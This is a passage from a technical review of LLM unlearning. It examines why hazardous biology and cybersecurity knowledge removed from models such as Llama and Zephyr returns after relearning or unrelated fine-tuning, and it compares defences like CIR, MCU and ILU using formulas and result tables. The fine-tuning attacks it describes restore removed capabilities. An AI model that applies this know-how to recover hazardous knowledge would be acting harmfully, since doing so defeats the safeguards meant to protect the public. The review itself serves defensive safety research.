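The fraction compares lengths, so it would also be 1 if fine-tuning had pushed the weights further away along the same line, but that is unlikely because the clause returned. A high fraction is also easier to get here than in a language model. The inputs of a clause play interchangeable roles, so erasure and fine-tuning will both tend to change their weights by similar amounts.

Training on other clauses can change the target clause's weights because every example contains some extra true inputs, and these can belong to the target clause. Those weights then have a nonzero gradient, the same condition that made selective weight edits vulnerable in the image and language experiments.

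### A few directions carry most of the change

Xiao and colleagues looked for the same retracing in a language model's activations. They recorded the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed forget-set text. Each output is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. A few of these directions, called components, account for most of the variance. Xiao and colleagues interpret them as encoding what many texts share, such as topic and grammar, and the many minor components as encoding details of single examples.

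Let h_o, h_u and h_r be the same activation in the original model, after unlearning and after relearning, and let v_k be the kth component. Two ratios track what happens along it:

change ratio = |(h_u − h_o) · v_k| / sum over all components j of |(h_u − h_o) · v_j|

recovery ratio = ((h_u − h_r) · v_k) / ((h_u − h_o) · v_k)

The change ratio is the component's share of the total change caused by unlearning. The recovery ratio is the fraction of the component's change that relearning reversed. If unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 along some component and relearning returns it to 9.5, the recovery ratio is 7.5/8, or 94%.

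Most of the change from GA on WMDP's cybersecurity material was in the few dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change in them. Minor components had changed little and recovered less. The pattern was the same for NPO and RMU, and for training with LoRA, which freezes the model and adjusts small added matrices.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference in recovery with an approximation:

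recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a positive constant. If c·σ² is 1 for a dominant component, it is 0.01 for a minor one with a hundredth of the variance. After five steps, the dominant component has recovered 1 − e⁻⁵, or about 99%, and the minor one 1 − e⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 5%.

The derivation assumes that activations respond almost linearly to changes in the weights, which is plausible only while the changes are small. It also assumes that a training step on one example moves other activations about equally in every direction, and that the relearning text varies along the same dominant components as the forgotten text. This last assumption is reasonable if the relearning text contains more of the same cybersecurity facts, but much less certain if it is school arithmetic.

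The formula alone implies only that minor components recover more slowly. In the example, the minor component would also be 99% restored after 500 steps. Xiao and colleagues therefore add an argument about noise. For a batch of B examples, the ratio of signal to noise in the relearning gradient is roughly √(Bρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of a component's variance that examples from the same context have in common. With 16 examples, this ratio is 12 if ρ is 0.9 and only 0.4 if ρ is 0.01. Along a minor component, the examples' gradients point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, so training on some facts gives little information about where the others used to be.

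### Keeping unlearning out of the shared directions

If shared directions recover first, unlearning should avoid changing them. Sondej and Yang (2025) had already built a method on this idea in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They argue that unlearning the capital of France can spill over to the capital of Italy because most of the many ways to make "Paris" less likely damage something general, such as the model's handling of the word "capital".

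CIR filters the two factors of each weight update, the incoming activation and the gradient at the output. It removes the average direction and the leading principal components from each (24 components for activations and 36 for gradients). This is based on the assumption that whatever is common across the forget set is not specific to any fact. CIR recomputes the components after every pass through the data.

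Sondej and Yang combined CIR with a new forget loss, MLP Breaking, which penalises overlap between an MLP's current output h and its original output h_o. In the simplified form that Xiao and colleagues use, the loss for one token is

max(0, h · h_o) / ‖h_o‖²

This value starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the two outputs are perpendicular. In one search over settings, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after relearning was 57.2% with an older, similar loss. Adding CIR lowered accuracy to 43.7%, and switching to MLP Breaking lowered it to 37.4%.

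Their headline comparison is less informative. They report that, on the biosecurity questions, CIR lowered accuracy after relearning 80 times as much as the best older method did. That ratio is large mainly because the older method had almost no effect. The fall from the original 64% to the 25% expected from guessing is only 39 points, so the older method must have lowered accuracy by about half a point at most.

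Sondej and Yang also propose a rule for predicting which forgetting will last. In 50 unlearning runs, they noted the accuracy at which the loss on the retain set first exceeded its starting value by 0.1%. Fine-tuning never restored accuracy above that level, so only the forgetting that came after the loss crossed this threshold was reversible. They found the 0.1% by trial and error, as the highest threshold at which the rule held, so the same runs can't also be used to test the rule.

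Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the defence that Xiao and colleagues propose, changes the loss and not the update. Before computing the loss, it strips the dominant part from the activations:

P(h) = h − sum over k from 0 to K − 1 of (h · v_k) v_k

The vector v_0 is the average direction, and the other vectors are the leading principal components. K is 32 for cybersecurity and 8 for biosecurity. Suppose an original MLP output is (10, 1), with the dominant component first. Plain MLP Breaking can bring its loss to zero by changing the 10 to −0.1 and leaving the 1 untouched, so relearning only has to restore the 10. MCU's loss excludes the dominant component, so it reaches zero only when the 1 is gone.

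The table gives the cybersecurity results. The relearning test again scores only held-out facts. The original model scored 57.6%, and 65.1% on MMLU.

| Method | MMLU after unlearning | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after relearning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% | 87% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% |
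| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 82% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

MCU alone adds little to RMU, lowering its accuracy after relearning by 0.7 points and its MMLU score by 3.5 points. With MLP Breaking, CIR made a much larger difference than MCU and kept general knowledge almost intact. MCU helps most when combined with CIR. The raw comparison slightly overstates this benefit, because MLP Breaking with CIR started at 20.2%, below the guessing level, and part of its later rise may only be a return to guessing. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared versions that started at nearly the same accuracy. Relearning raised accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9% without MCU and from 23.9% to 32.6% with it, though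 the MCU version needed about twice as many unlearning steps.

That comparison is also evidence against the 0.1% rule. The version without MCU raised the loss on WikiText, a general sample of Wikipedia articles, by only 0.01%, yet relearning partly reversed the forgetting, adding 15 points. WikiText is not the retain set that the rule refers to, so the result doesn't exactly contradict the rule.

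The best evidence for the principal-component account comes from changing which directions MCU removes. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning was 37.2% without MCU and 31.6% when MCU removed the dominant components. Removing 32 random directions instead had little effect (37.6%), as did removing the 32 components after the dominant ones (36.9%). Accuracy after relearning was also lower with MCU on two other models, Gemma2-9B (24.3%, compared with 30.3% without it) and Qwen3-8B (36.4%, compared with 41.7%).

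MCU isn't always the best addition to CIR. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains against the worst small change to the weights, did better on the cybersecurity questions, where it held accuracy after relearning to 28.5%. MCU did better on biosecurity, with 26.4% against SAM's 31.4%, and on the years of historical events, with 30.9% against 36.9%.

All these relearning tests train on forgotten data rather than on an unrelated task such as arithmetic or film reviews. Direct relearning is usually harsher, so a model that survives it will probably survive an ordinary fine-tuning run too, but this isn't guaranteed. For TOFU's fictitious writers, training on questions about other people restored names that training on questions about the forgotten people did not. Neither pair of experiments measured plasticity.

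Another drawback of selectivity is that unlearning a fact in one language may leave it largely intact in others. Sondej and Yang calculated how strongly an update that unlearns the English sentence about Paris affects its translations. The German sentence was affected 54% as strongly as the English one, the Russian 16% and the Portuguese 4%. These figures are for plain unlearning in a small model, and a more selective method could well transfer less. The forget set would then need the same fact in every language that matters. CIR's forget sets were also small, with three short sentences for each of 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions.

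### Damage that reverses and damage that doesn't

CIR and MCU try to choose where unlearning acts, while Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, ask how extensive it has to be. They call forgetting catastrophic if performance collapses on both the retain set and the forget set, and reversible if brief fine-tuning nearly restores performance on the forget set. A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

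To measure the change inside the model, they calculate how far each layer's average activation has moved in the plane of the original model's first two principal components, then average these distances over layers. The table gives results for Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, after 100 successive unlearning requests with GA. The material was arXiv abstracts and computer code, and relearning used all of it again. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

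| Learning rate of unlearning | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Forget accuracy, relearned | Retain accuracy, relearned | Distance, unlearned | Distance, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Right after unlearning, the models in the last two rows have nearly the same accuracy. Both look ruined, but one recovers completely after relearning. The distance distinguishes them before any relearning. It also shows that the model whose forgetting was permanent had lost everything else as well.

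The distance can't be used to compare different methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GA moved the activations farther than NPO at a high learning rate did (2.56 versus 1.26), yet relearning brought forget accuracy back to 77.2% after GA and 43.6% after NPO. A developer could use the distance to compare settings of one method on one model, but a threshold taken from another method or model would be misleading.

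Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned Yi-6B on unrelated text after gradient ascent (GA) had reduced its accuracy on the forget set to zero. Accuracy had stayed at zero with prompting tricks, with five forget-set examples in the prompt, and with the weights rounded to four bits. Fine-tuning gradually restored it as the amount of unrelated text grew.

| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | Unrelated text | Retain set | Forget set |
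|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 67.3% |
| 30% | 6.5% | 11.2% | 75.8% |
| 60% | 38.8% | 45.2% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 65.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% |

With the full amount of unrelated text, the recovered share is 65.7/78.9, or 83%. This is less worrying than it looks, because at neighbouring settings GA had nearly destroyed performance on the retain set too, so much of the recovery must be the model regaining its general ability to handle text. A model that had never seen these abstracts would also predict a good part of them, but we can't tell how much without a retrained reference.

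WAGLE, which restricts unlearning to the most influential weights, came closest to the ideal. It reduced Yi-6B's forget accuracy to 27.8%, and unrelated fine-tuning raised it only to 31.5%, recovering 7% of the lost accuracy. With gentler settings and half the retain set as the fine-tuning data, 22% was recovered. Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible". The "seemingly" is needed because they did not test fine-tuning on forgotten data with WAGLE, and in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to undo unlearning. The model in the first test also lost 14 points on the retain set, a large drop for forgetting described as non-catastrophic.

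### A shift that hides facts and then withdraws

A model can also recover facts that it forgot simply because it learned something new. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of forgetting in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They trained a small language model on biographies of invented people in two groups, A and B. The answers about these people, such as home towns and employers, came from one half of a list for group A and from the other half for group B. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed, partly returned although A never reappeared in the data, and then slowly declined for good.

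They reproduced this in a much simpler network, where each fact has a key, the list of numbers that the network uses to look it up:

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

All facts share μ, e_i belongs to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Training on a new fact moves the internal state of an old one in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is approximately α. Early in training, all the new facts push toward B's half of the answers, so every old state shifts by nearly the same vector. As a result, answers from that half outscore the answers about A. The old states hardly move relative to one another, so the information that distinguishes the old facts remains.

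The recovery depends on normalization, a step in which the network rescales each state to a fixed length. Suppose the part of a state that is specific to one fact has length 1, and the shared shift, at right angles to it, has grown to length 3. The total length is √10, and dividing by it shrinks the specific part to 0.32. The shrinking helps while the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, the shift shrinks them too, so further training removes it, and the old facts reappear as a side effect. The final decline comes from small changes to individual facts, which keep accumulating.

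When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average shift from the small language model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on real text. Its old facts collapsed and came back after it learned random facts about invented people, but they stayed lost after it learned who makes certain real products. A product's type gives some information about its maker, so the shared shift remains useful and training doesn't remove it.

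In both cases, most of the lost facts were still there. When Palit and colleagues removed the largest single-direction component from the change in each weight matrix, recall largely returned. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. They tested only one pretrained model and no unlearned models. The basic effect was already known from experiments they cite from the 1980s and 1990s, in which small networks regained forgotten associations while learning unrelated ones.

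### Where the explanations agree and how to separate them

According to all these explanations, unlearning mostly disturbs something that many examples share, and later training repairs it because the repair helps with the new training objective. The shared thing may be a direction in the activations, a group of weights or, in TOFU, the opening words of an answer. The explanations also all imply that accuracy right after unlearning cannot show whether a fact is gone.

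In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the influence that unlearning adds against a forgotten answer. They score each neuron's influence on the answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. After unlearning, neurons that supported the answer had lost some influence, but neurons that opposed it had generally gained more. This resembles the inhibitor that Qian and colleagues built into very small models. Yang, Kim and colleagues' method, SSIUU, penalises changes in the opposing influence so that unlearning has to weaken the supporting neurons.

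SSIUU resisted direct relearning better than RMU. Llama-3.2-3B originally answered 92% of questions about celebrities correctly, and unlearning cut this to zero. Training on a tenth of the forgotten questions then raised accuracy on the others to 14.8% after SSIUU and 52.6% after RMU. The difference was much smaller after training on unrelated instruction data, when accuracy was 13.3% with SSIUU and 14.3% with RMU. For Qwen-2.5, training on unrelated instruction data gave 13.0% with SSIUU and 23.8% with RMU.

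If added suppression is the main cause, switching off the opposing neurons should restore the answers without any training and hardly change performance on the retain set. If unlearning damaged shared machinery, switching off those neurons should do less, and forgotten and retained knowledge should recover together. The two did recover together in the MUSE news results, which looked more like shared damage.

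A shared shift would be easy to detect, because subtracting one vector should restore many facts at once. RMU is designed to create something close to such a shift. In experiments by Łucki and colleagues, cancelling the corresponding directions fully restored the RMU model's biology accuracy, but did not fully restore the NPO model's. A shared shift therefore seems to explain RMU well but NPO only partly. The RMU explanation still needs to be tested by fine-tuning an RMU model on arithmetic and checking whether the same directions shrink as biology accuracy recovers.

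In Xiao and colleagues' formula, the fraction recovered depends on a direction's variance and not on how far unlearning moved the model along it. Xu and colleagues' measurements suggest that distance matters too. All the movements they measured were along the two directions of greatest variance, where the formula predicts the fullest recovery, yet relearning reversed 78% and 88% of the two smaller movements and only 21% of the largest. That last movement is far too large for a linear approximation to hold, so the formula may still be right for ordinary unlearning. Moving a model different distances along one component, then fine-tuning each version in the same way, would show at what distance the formula stops holding.

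Another test would be to fine-tune copies of an unlearned model on two sets of questions with almost identical wording, one with arbitrary answers and the other with answers that the questions hint at. The two sets would produce activations with nearly the same principal components, so the variance formula predicts similar recovery. If the mechanism that Palit and colleagues describe also governs unlearning, the arbitrary answers should restore more of the unlearned knowledge.

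## Invariant unlearning: a penalty computed on an unrelated task

If later training brings knowledge back by repairing what unlearning disturbed, a developer could try to unlearn in a way that leaves nothing for later training to repair. Wang and colleagues' invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) attempts this by adding a penalty to the unlearning loss, computed on an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, usually the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. The penalty comes from invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method developed for classifiers that fail when conditions change.

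### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographed cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert, so the classifier learns to rely on the background and fails on a cow on a beach. They propose separating the training data into groups, called environments, by where or how it was collected. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on grass in one environment and 90% in another. The best rule based on grass then differs between the two, while the best rule based on the animal's shape stays the same.

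For example, let Y equal X₁ plus noise with variance σ², and let X₂ equal Y plus noise with variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10 and 0.95 where it is 20. The best prediction from X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both environments. A predictor that relies on X₂ will also fail badly if something later changes X₂ without changing Y.

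IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a predictor w, which turns features into an answer. It looks for features on which a single predictor is the best possible in every environment:

minimise over Φ and w: sum over environments e of R_e(w∘Φ), where w must minimise R_e(w∘Φ) in each environment separately

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. The condition is expensive to enforce, because checking it in each environment is an optimisation problem in itself. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore simplify it in three steps. They replace the strict condition with a penalty for missing it. They fix w in advance, since Φ can absorb any change to it. Finally, they show that for linear predictors a single number, w = 1, is enough. With a convex loss, 1 is the best multiplier exactly when the derivative of the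 loss with respect to w is zero there. The result is a practical version called IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: sum over e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The positive number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Where the model has several outputs, w multiplies all of them.

### From IRMv1 to ILU

Wang and colleagues treat a fine-tuning task as an environment that the unlearned model will meet later. They keep the penalty from IRMv1 but replace the prediction loss with the whole unlearning loss L(θ), which already includes the forget and retain terms:

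L_ILU(θ) = L(θ) + λ · sum over fine-tuning datasets D of (dℓ_D(w·θ)/dw at w = 1)²

In this formula, ℓ_D(w·θ) is the average loss on dataset D after multiplying the model's outputs by w. For a language model, these outputs are its logits, the scores it gives to the possible next tokens. The softmax function turns the logits z_j into probabilities, and with the multiplier included it gives

p_j(w) = exp(w·z_j) / sum over k of exp(w·z_k)

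If c is the correct token, the loss is the negative logarithm of its probability:

ℓ(w) = −log p_c(w) = −w·z_c + log( sum over j of exp(w·z_j) )

Differentiating the first term gives −z_c. Differentiating the second gives the average of the logits, weighted by their probabilities. At w = 1, therefore,

dℓ/dw = (sum over j of p_j·z_j) − z_c

which is the model's expected logit minus the correct logit. The penalty is the square of this difference, after averaging it over the data.

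Suppose a model gives two possible tokens logits of 2 and 0, and the first token is correct. The first token's probability is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, so the expected logit is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. The derivative is 1.76 − 2, or about −0.24, and the penalty is about 0.057. Because the derivative is negative, raising the multiplier slightly above 1 would lower the loss by making the model more confident. If the second token is correct instead, the derivative is 1.76 − 0 = 1.76 and the penalty is 3.10, because the model is confident and wrong.

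Because the penalty uses the average derivative over the dataset, a zero penalty means that the model's overall level of confidence is right, whether or not it does the task well. For example, a model that gives logits of 2 and 0 on every question and answers 88% of them correctly has an average derivative of zero, since its many small negative values cancel its few large positive ones.

### What a single number can constrain

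Fine-tuning leaves a model alone only if the gradient is zero for every weight, and the ILU penalty covers very little of that gradient. The last layer computes the logits as z = W·h, where h is the final list of activations and W a matrix of weights. Multiplying the logits by w is the same as multiplying W by w, so by the chain rule

dℓ/dw = sum over i and j of W_ij · ∂ℓ/∂W_ij

This is the inner product of the last layer's weights, W, with their gradient. It restricts how the loss changes in one direction, scaling W up or down, and leaves billions of other directions free. For example, suppose a model gives three tokens logits of 1, 0.76 and −1, and the second token is correct. The expected logit is also 0.76, so the penalty is zero. But the correct token has a probability of only 41%, so ordinary training would keep changing the weights.

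The penalty has no biology term either. To first order, the effect of a fine-tuning step on forgotten answers depends on g_F · g_D, but the penalty doesn't include g_F. It doesn't require the arithmetic gradient to be small or perpendicular to the gradient that would bring the forgotten answers back.

IRM's own theory gives little help. The standard version of ILU uses only one extra dataset, so it can't compare environments to learn what is stable across them. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance can carry over to new environments, but only for linear models and with enough sufficiently diverse environments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models. They also note that a model whose outputs are all zero gets no penalty, and they rely on the prediction loss to rule it out. ILU has no prediction loss on the arithmetic data, so a model that assigned every token equal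 probability there would get no penalty. Only the retain loss, computed on Wikipedia text, would discourage this.

IRMv1 has failed in published tests even on the problem it was built for. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study a case with two clues to a yes-or-no label. One clue is right 90% of the time in every environment. The other is right 80% and 75% of the time in two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The squared-error loss in the test environment is 0.18 for full IRM, which ignores the unreliable clue, 0.28 for ordinary training, and 0.38 for the version of IRM with a single scalar multiplier. They prove that the scalar version can fail this way even with infinitely many training environments and unlimited data. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that, with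 small samples, the IRMv1 penalty can be close to zero even when the predictor isn't invariant.

These failures concern predictions in new environments rather than unlearning, so they don't show that ILU fails, but they do mean that the case for it has to rest on experiments. The README in the official code repository, OPTML-Group's *Unlearn-ILU*, gives the folder layout and a command for running experiments, and describes the code as "on going", but doesn't explain how the program calculates the penalty. The sampling method could matter, because squaring the average from a single batch also penalises differences between examples. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the averages from two separate batches.

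If ILU works, it is most likely because the penalty indirectly protects general machinery that arithmetic needs, rather than because of invariance. Lowering the penalty sends a training signal from the arithmetic problems back through the whole network at every unlearning step. This may limit the damage from unlearning, so fine-tuning on later tasks would have less to repair. Adding the same arithmetic problems to the retain set and training on them in the ordinary way might work as well. That would be the most useful control, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

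### Results on hazardous biology

The main experiment used Zephyr-7B and WMDP's biology questions, on which the original model scored 64%. Wang and colleagues unlearned the material with RMU and ILU together, then fine-tuned copies of the model on the same six tasks that had raised the undefended RMU model's accuracy from 32% to an average of 58%. They computed the penalty on GSM8K alone and on GSM8K, AGNews and WinoGrande together. As before, each forget accuracy after fine-tuning is an average of three measurements during the run.

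| Fine-tuning task | Forget accuracy, penalty on GSM8K | Forget accuracy, penalty on three datasets | New-task accuracy, RMU alone | New-task accuracy, penalty on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 33% | – | – |
| GSM8K | 36% | 37% | 42.4% | 42.0% |
| AGNews | 33% | 37% | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| SST-2 | 38% | 35% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| WinoGrande | 33% | 38% | 87.3% | 85.7% |
| MNLI | 35% | 34% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
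| QQP | 34% | 36% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| Average | 35% | 36% | 82.4% | 82.3% |

With the GSM8K penalty, the recovered share is (35 − 32) / (64 − 32), or about 9%, compared with 81% for RMU alone. The penalty did not measurably reduce general knowledge, as the MMLU score was 57.6% with it and 57.5% without it. For NPO, ILU lowered forget accuracy from 48% to 44% before fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed at about 44% afterwards, still well above the guessing level.

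The new-task scores matter because a defence can also prevent recovery by making the model worse at learning anything. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained several unlearned models to sort news articles. One defended model regained only 0.3 points on forgotten TOFU authors, while the undefended one regained 2.9. But the defended model also scored lower on the news task, at 78.9% compared with 82.0%. ILU passes this check on Zephyr, where its average accuracy on the new tasks almost equals that of RMU alone.

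Adding datasets to the penalty didn't help. If the penalty worked by making the model invariant across tasks, three tasks should give better protection than one, and the tasks in the penalty should be the safest. With three datasets, forget accuracy was 37% or 38% after training on tasks in the penalty and between 34% and 36% after training on the other three tasks. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they show no sign of protection specific to the tasks in the penalty. Wang and colleagues suggest that several datasets make the optimisation harder, because unlearning must then agree with several fine-tuning directions at once. The comparison also wasn't quite equal, because each of the three datasets supplied 16 examples per step, while GSM8K alone supplied 48.

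Computing the penalty on the forget set worked less well than computing it on arithmetic. The formula suggests that this is because the penalty conflicts with the unlearning part of the loss. Unlearning makes correct answers unlikely, which raises the expected logit above the correct one. The penalty then pulls the two together, which can raise the correct logit again. Arithmetic data largely avoid this conflict.

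### Results on news and novels

On MUSE, Wang and colleagues combined ILU with NPO, again computing the penalty on GSM8K. The table gives scores on the material the model was supposed to forget.

| Fine-tuning task | BBC news, verbatim | BBC news, knowledge | Harry Potter, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.40 | 63.90 | 59.40 |
| ILU, no fine-tuning | 0.00 | 46.97 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 49.97 | 31.47 |
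| AGNews | 0.00 | 44.95 | 14.37 |
| SST-2 | 0.00 | 44.12 | 23.63 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | 48.68 | 20.03 |
| MNLI | 0.00 | 47.84 | 28.54 |
| QQP | 2.07 | 46.17 | 24.78 |

ILU's most impressive result is its verbatim score of zero after fine-tuning. NPO alone averaged 29.4 after the same fine-tuning, and reached 57.27 after WinoGrande. But zero is well below the target of about 21, the score of a model trained without the articles. Knowledge of the articles hardly changed with fine-tuning, but it started at 47, far above the 33 of a model that had never seen them, so ILU kept the model from reciting the articles but left much of what it knew about their content.

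NPO's forgetting failed most completely after fine-tuning on WinoGrande, but some of ILU's advantage there may come from having learned less of the task. After fine-tuning, the NPO model answered 67.4% of WinoGrande questions correctly, and the ILU model only 59.0%. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%, and the ILU model gained roughly half as much over guessing as the NPO model. The other five tasks showed no such gap.

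For the Harry Potter books, ILU reduced the return of unlearned knowledge but did not prevent it. The average knowledge score after fine-tuning was 23.8, a recovered share of 40%, compared with 59% for NPO alone. Fine-tuning on arithmetic restored the most knowledge, even though the penalty had been computed on arithmetic. Before fine-tuning, ILU had also done more damage to retained material, lowering its score from 66.9 to 45.2, while NPO alone lowered it to 57.2. Fine-tuning repaired most of this damage, and some of the forgotten knowledge returned with it, as had happened with NPO on the news articles.

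### Choosing the strength, and the cost

The weight λ needs careful tuning. Wang and colleagues found that at 0.05 the penalty was too weak to resist fine-tuning, even though the model had forgotten well beforehand. Values above 0.1 could weaken the forgetting. This suggests a narrow useful range, but they report searching values from 0.1 to 2.0, almost all of which are in the region they warn about. The best value may well depend on the model and the unlearning method. To find it, a developer would have to fine-tune models unlearned with different values of λ and measure how much knowledge returned, which takes additional compute.

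Wang and colleagues also compared ILU with two other defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using NPO as the base method. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model to behave as intended while its internal activations are disturbed. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. The original model scored 72% on the biology questions.

| Method | Forget accuracy before fine-tuning | Average after six tasks | Recovered share | New-task accuracy | Training time |
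|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 27% | 39% | 27% | 85.5% | 15 minutes |
| LAT | 28% | 36% | 18% | 85.4% | 21 minutes |
| TAR | 28% | 30% | 5% | 86.2% | 7,442 minutes |
| NPO + ILU | 27% | 30% | 7% | 85.8% | 118 minutes |

ILU matched TAR's forget accuracy after fine-tuning, and took about two hours to run where TAR took more than five days. ILU still took nearly eight times as long as NPO alone. None of the defences made the model noticeably worse at the new tasks. All the methods started from almost the same forget accuracy, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between NPO and ILU on Zephyr.

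A later benchmark partly supports these results. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including ILU under the name NPO+IRM. They fine-tuned each model for 250 steps on GSM8K, SST-2 or MNLI, and ILU made NPO more resistant to this fine-tuning. Direct relearning undid more of the unlearning than any of the three tasks did. The benchmark is not independent confirmation, because some of the researchers who ran it also developed ILU.

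### The task-vector explanation

To explain why ILU works, Wang and colleagues compare the directions in which training moves a model's weights. A task vector is a model's weights after training minus its weights before. Let τ_u be the change made by unlearning, τ_ft the change made by fine-tuning the original model, and τ_later the change made by fine-tuning the unlearned model. They compare these vectors by cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

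| Vectors compared | NPO | NPO + ILU |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning and fine-tuning the original (τ_u, τ_ft) | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| Later fine-tuning and unlearning (τ_later, τ_u) | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| Later fine-tuning and fine-tuning the original (τ_later, τ_ft) | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Their argument rests on the middle row. Fine-tuning the NPO model partly reverses the unlearning, while fine-tuning the ILU model moves almost at right angles to it. The cosine alone doesn't show how much unlearning the later training reversed, because that also depends on how far each step moved:

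share reversed = −cos(τ_later, τ_u) · ‖τ_later‖ / ‖τ_u‖

If fine-tuning moved the NPO model's weights half as far as unlearning had, it reversed 0.41 × 0.5, or about 20%, of the movement from unlearning. If it moved them a tenth as far, it reversed about 4%. Wang and colleagues report the angles but not how far the weights moved.

The bottom row conflicts with the paper's own criterion. By that criterion, a later change aligned with τ_ft, meaning a cosine of zero or more, signals a shift back toward recovery. Both models meet this condition, but ILU's cosine is higher, at 0.36 against 0.16, so ILU should be the less resistant of the two. A more natural reading is that a model with a high value learns the new task in much the same way as the original model did, which is desirable as long as it doesn't also undo the unlearning.

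In the top row, which may be the most informative, NPO moved the weights in nearly the opposite direction to fine-tuning, and ILU did so less. This would fit the idea that the penalty limits damage to abilities that new tasks need, leaving less for later training to repair. But NPO's cosine of −0.92 is surprising for two supposedly unrelated changes, since random directions among billions of weights would have a cosine close to zero. Wang and colleagues call a dataset unrelated when its task vector is nearly perpendicular to that of the forget set. One set of angles from one pair of models also can't show that the angles caused the resistance.

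### A retest of the released models

The 2026 retest on Llama-3-8B, which found that arithmetic training badly damaged RMU, included two released ILU models. It fine-tuned each model on GSM8K and measured accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original model scored 73.2%.

| Model | Biology before | Biology after | Recovered share | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
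| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU + ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO + ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% | 57.1% |

The ILU models recovered less than the undefended ones, but far more than Wang and colleagues had reported. For RMU with ILU, the recovered share was 61% in the retest and 9% in their tests, though theirs used Zephyr. NPO with ILU allows a closer comparison, because both experiments fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, which the penalty also uses. Forget accuracy started at 27% in both, then averaged 30% in the original experiment and reached 44.3% in the retest.

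Averaging over the run can't account for all of this. If the model had stayed at the guessing level of 25% for the first two of the three measurements, its final accuracy would have to be 40% for the average to be 30%, and that is still 4 points below the retest. If it had scored a more plausible 27% on the first two, the final value would be 36%. Sampling error is also too small to explain the gap, since it is between one and two points with nearly 1,300 questions.

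Differences in how the two groups fine-tuned their models could easily be large enough to explain why their results differ. Tests by Chen and colleagues showed how much the learning rate alone can change recovery. Wang and colleagues chose learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.0001 and stopped when accuracy on the new task levelled off, so a longer or more aggressive run might have restored more. Such results are also unstable. On the multiple-choice questions in the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, RMU resisted unrelated fine-tuning better than NPO did, the reverse of what both the Zephyr experiment and the retest found.

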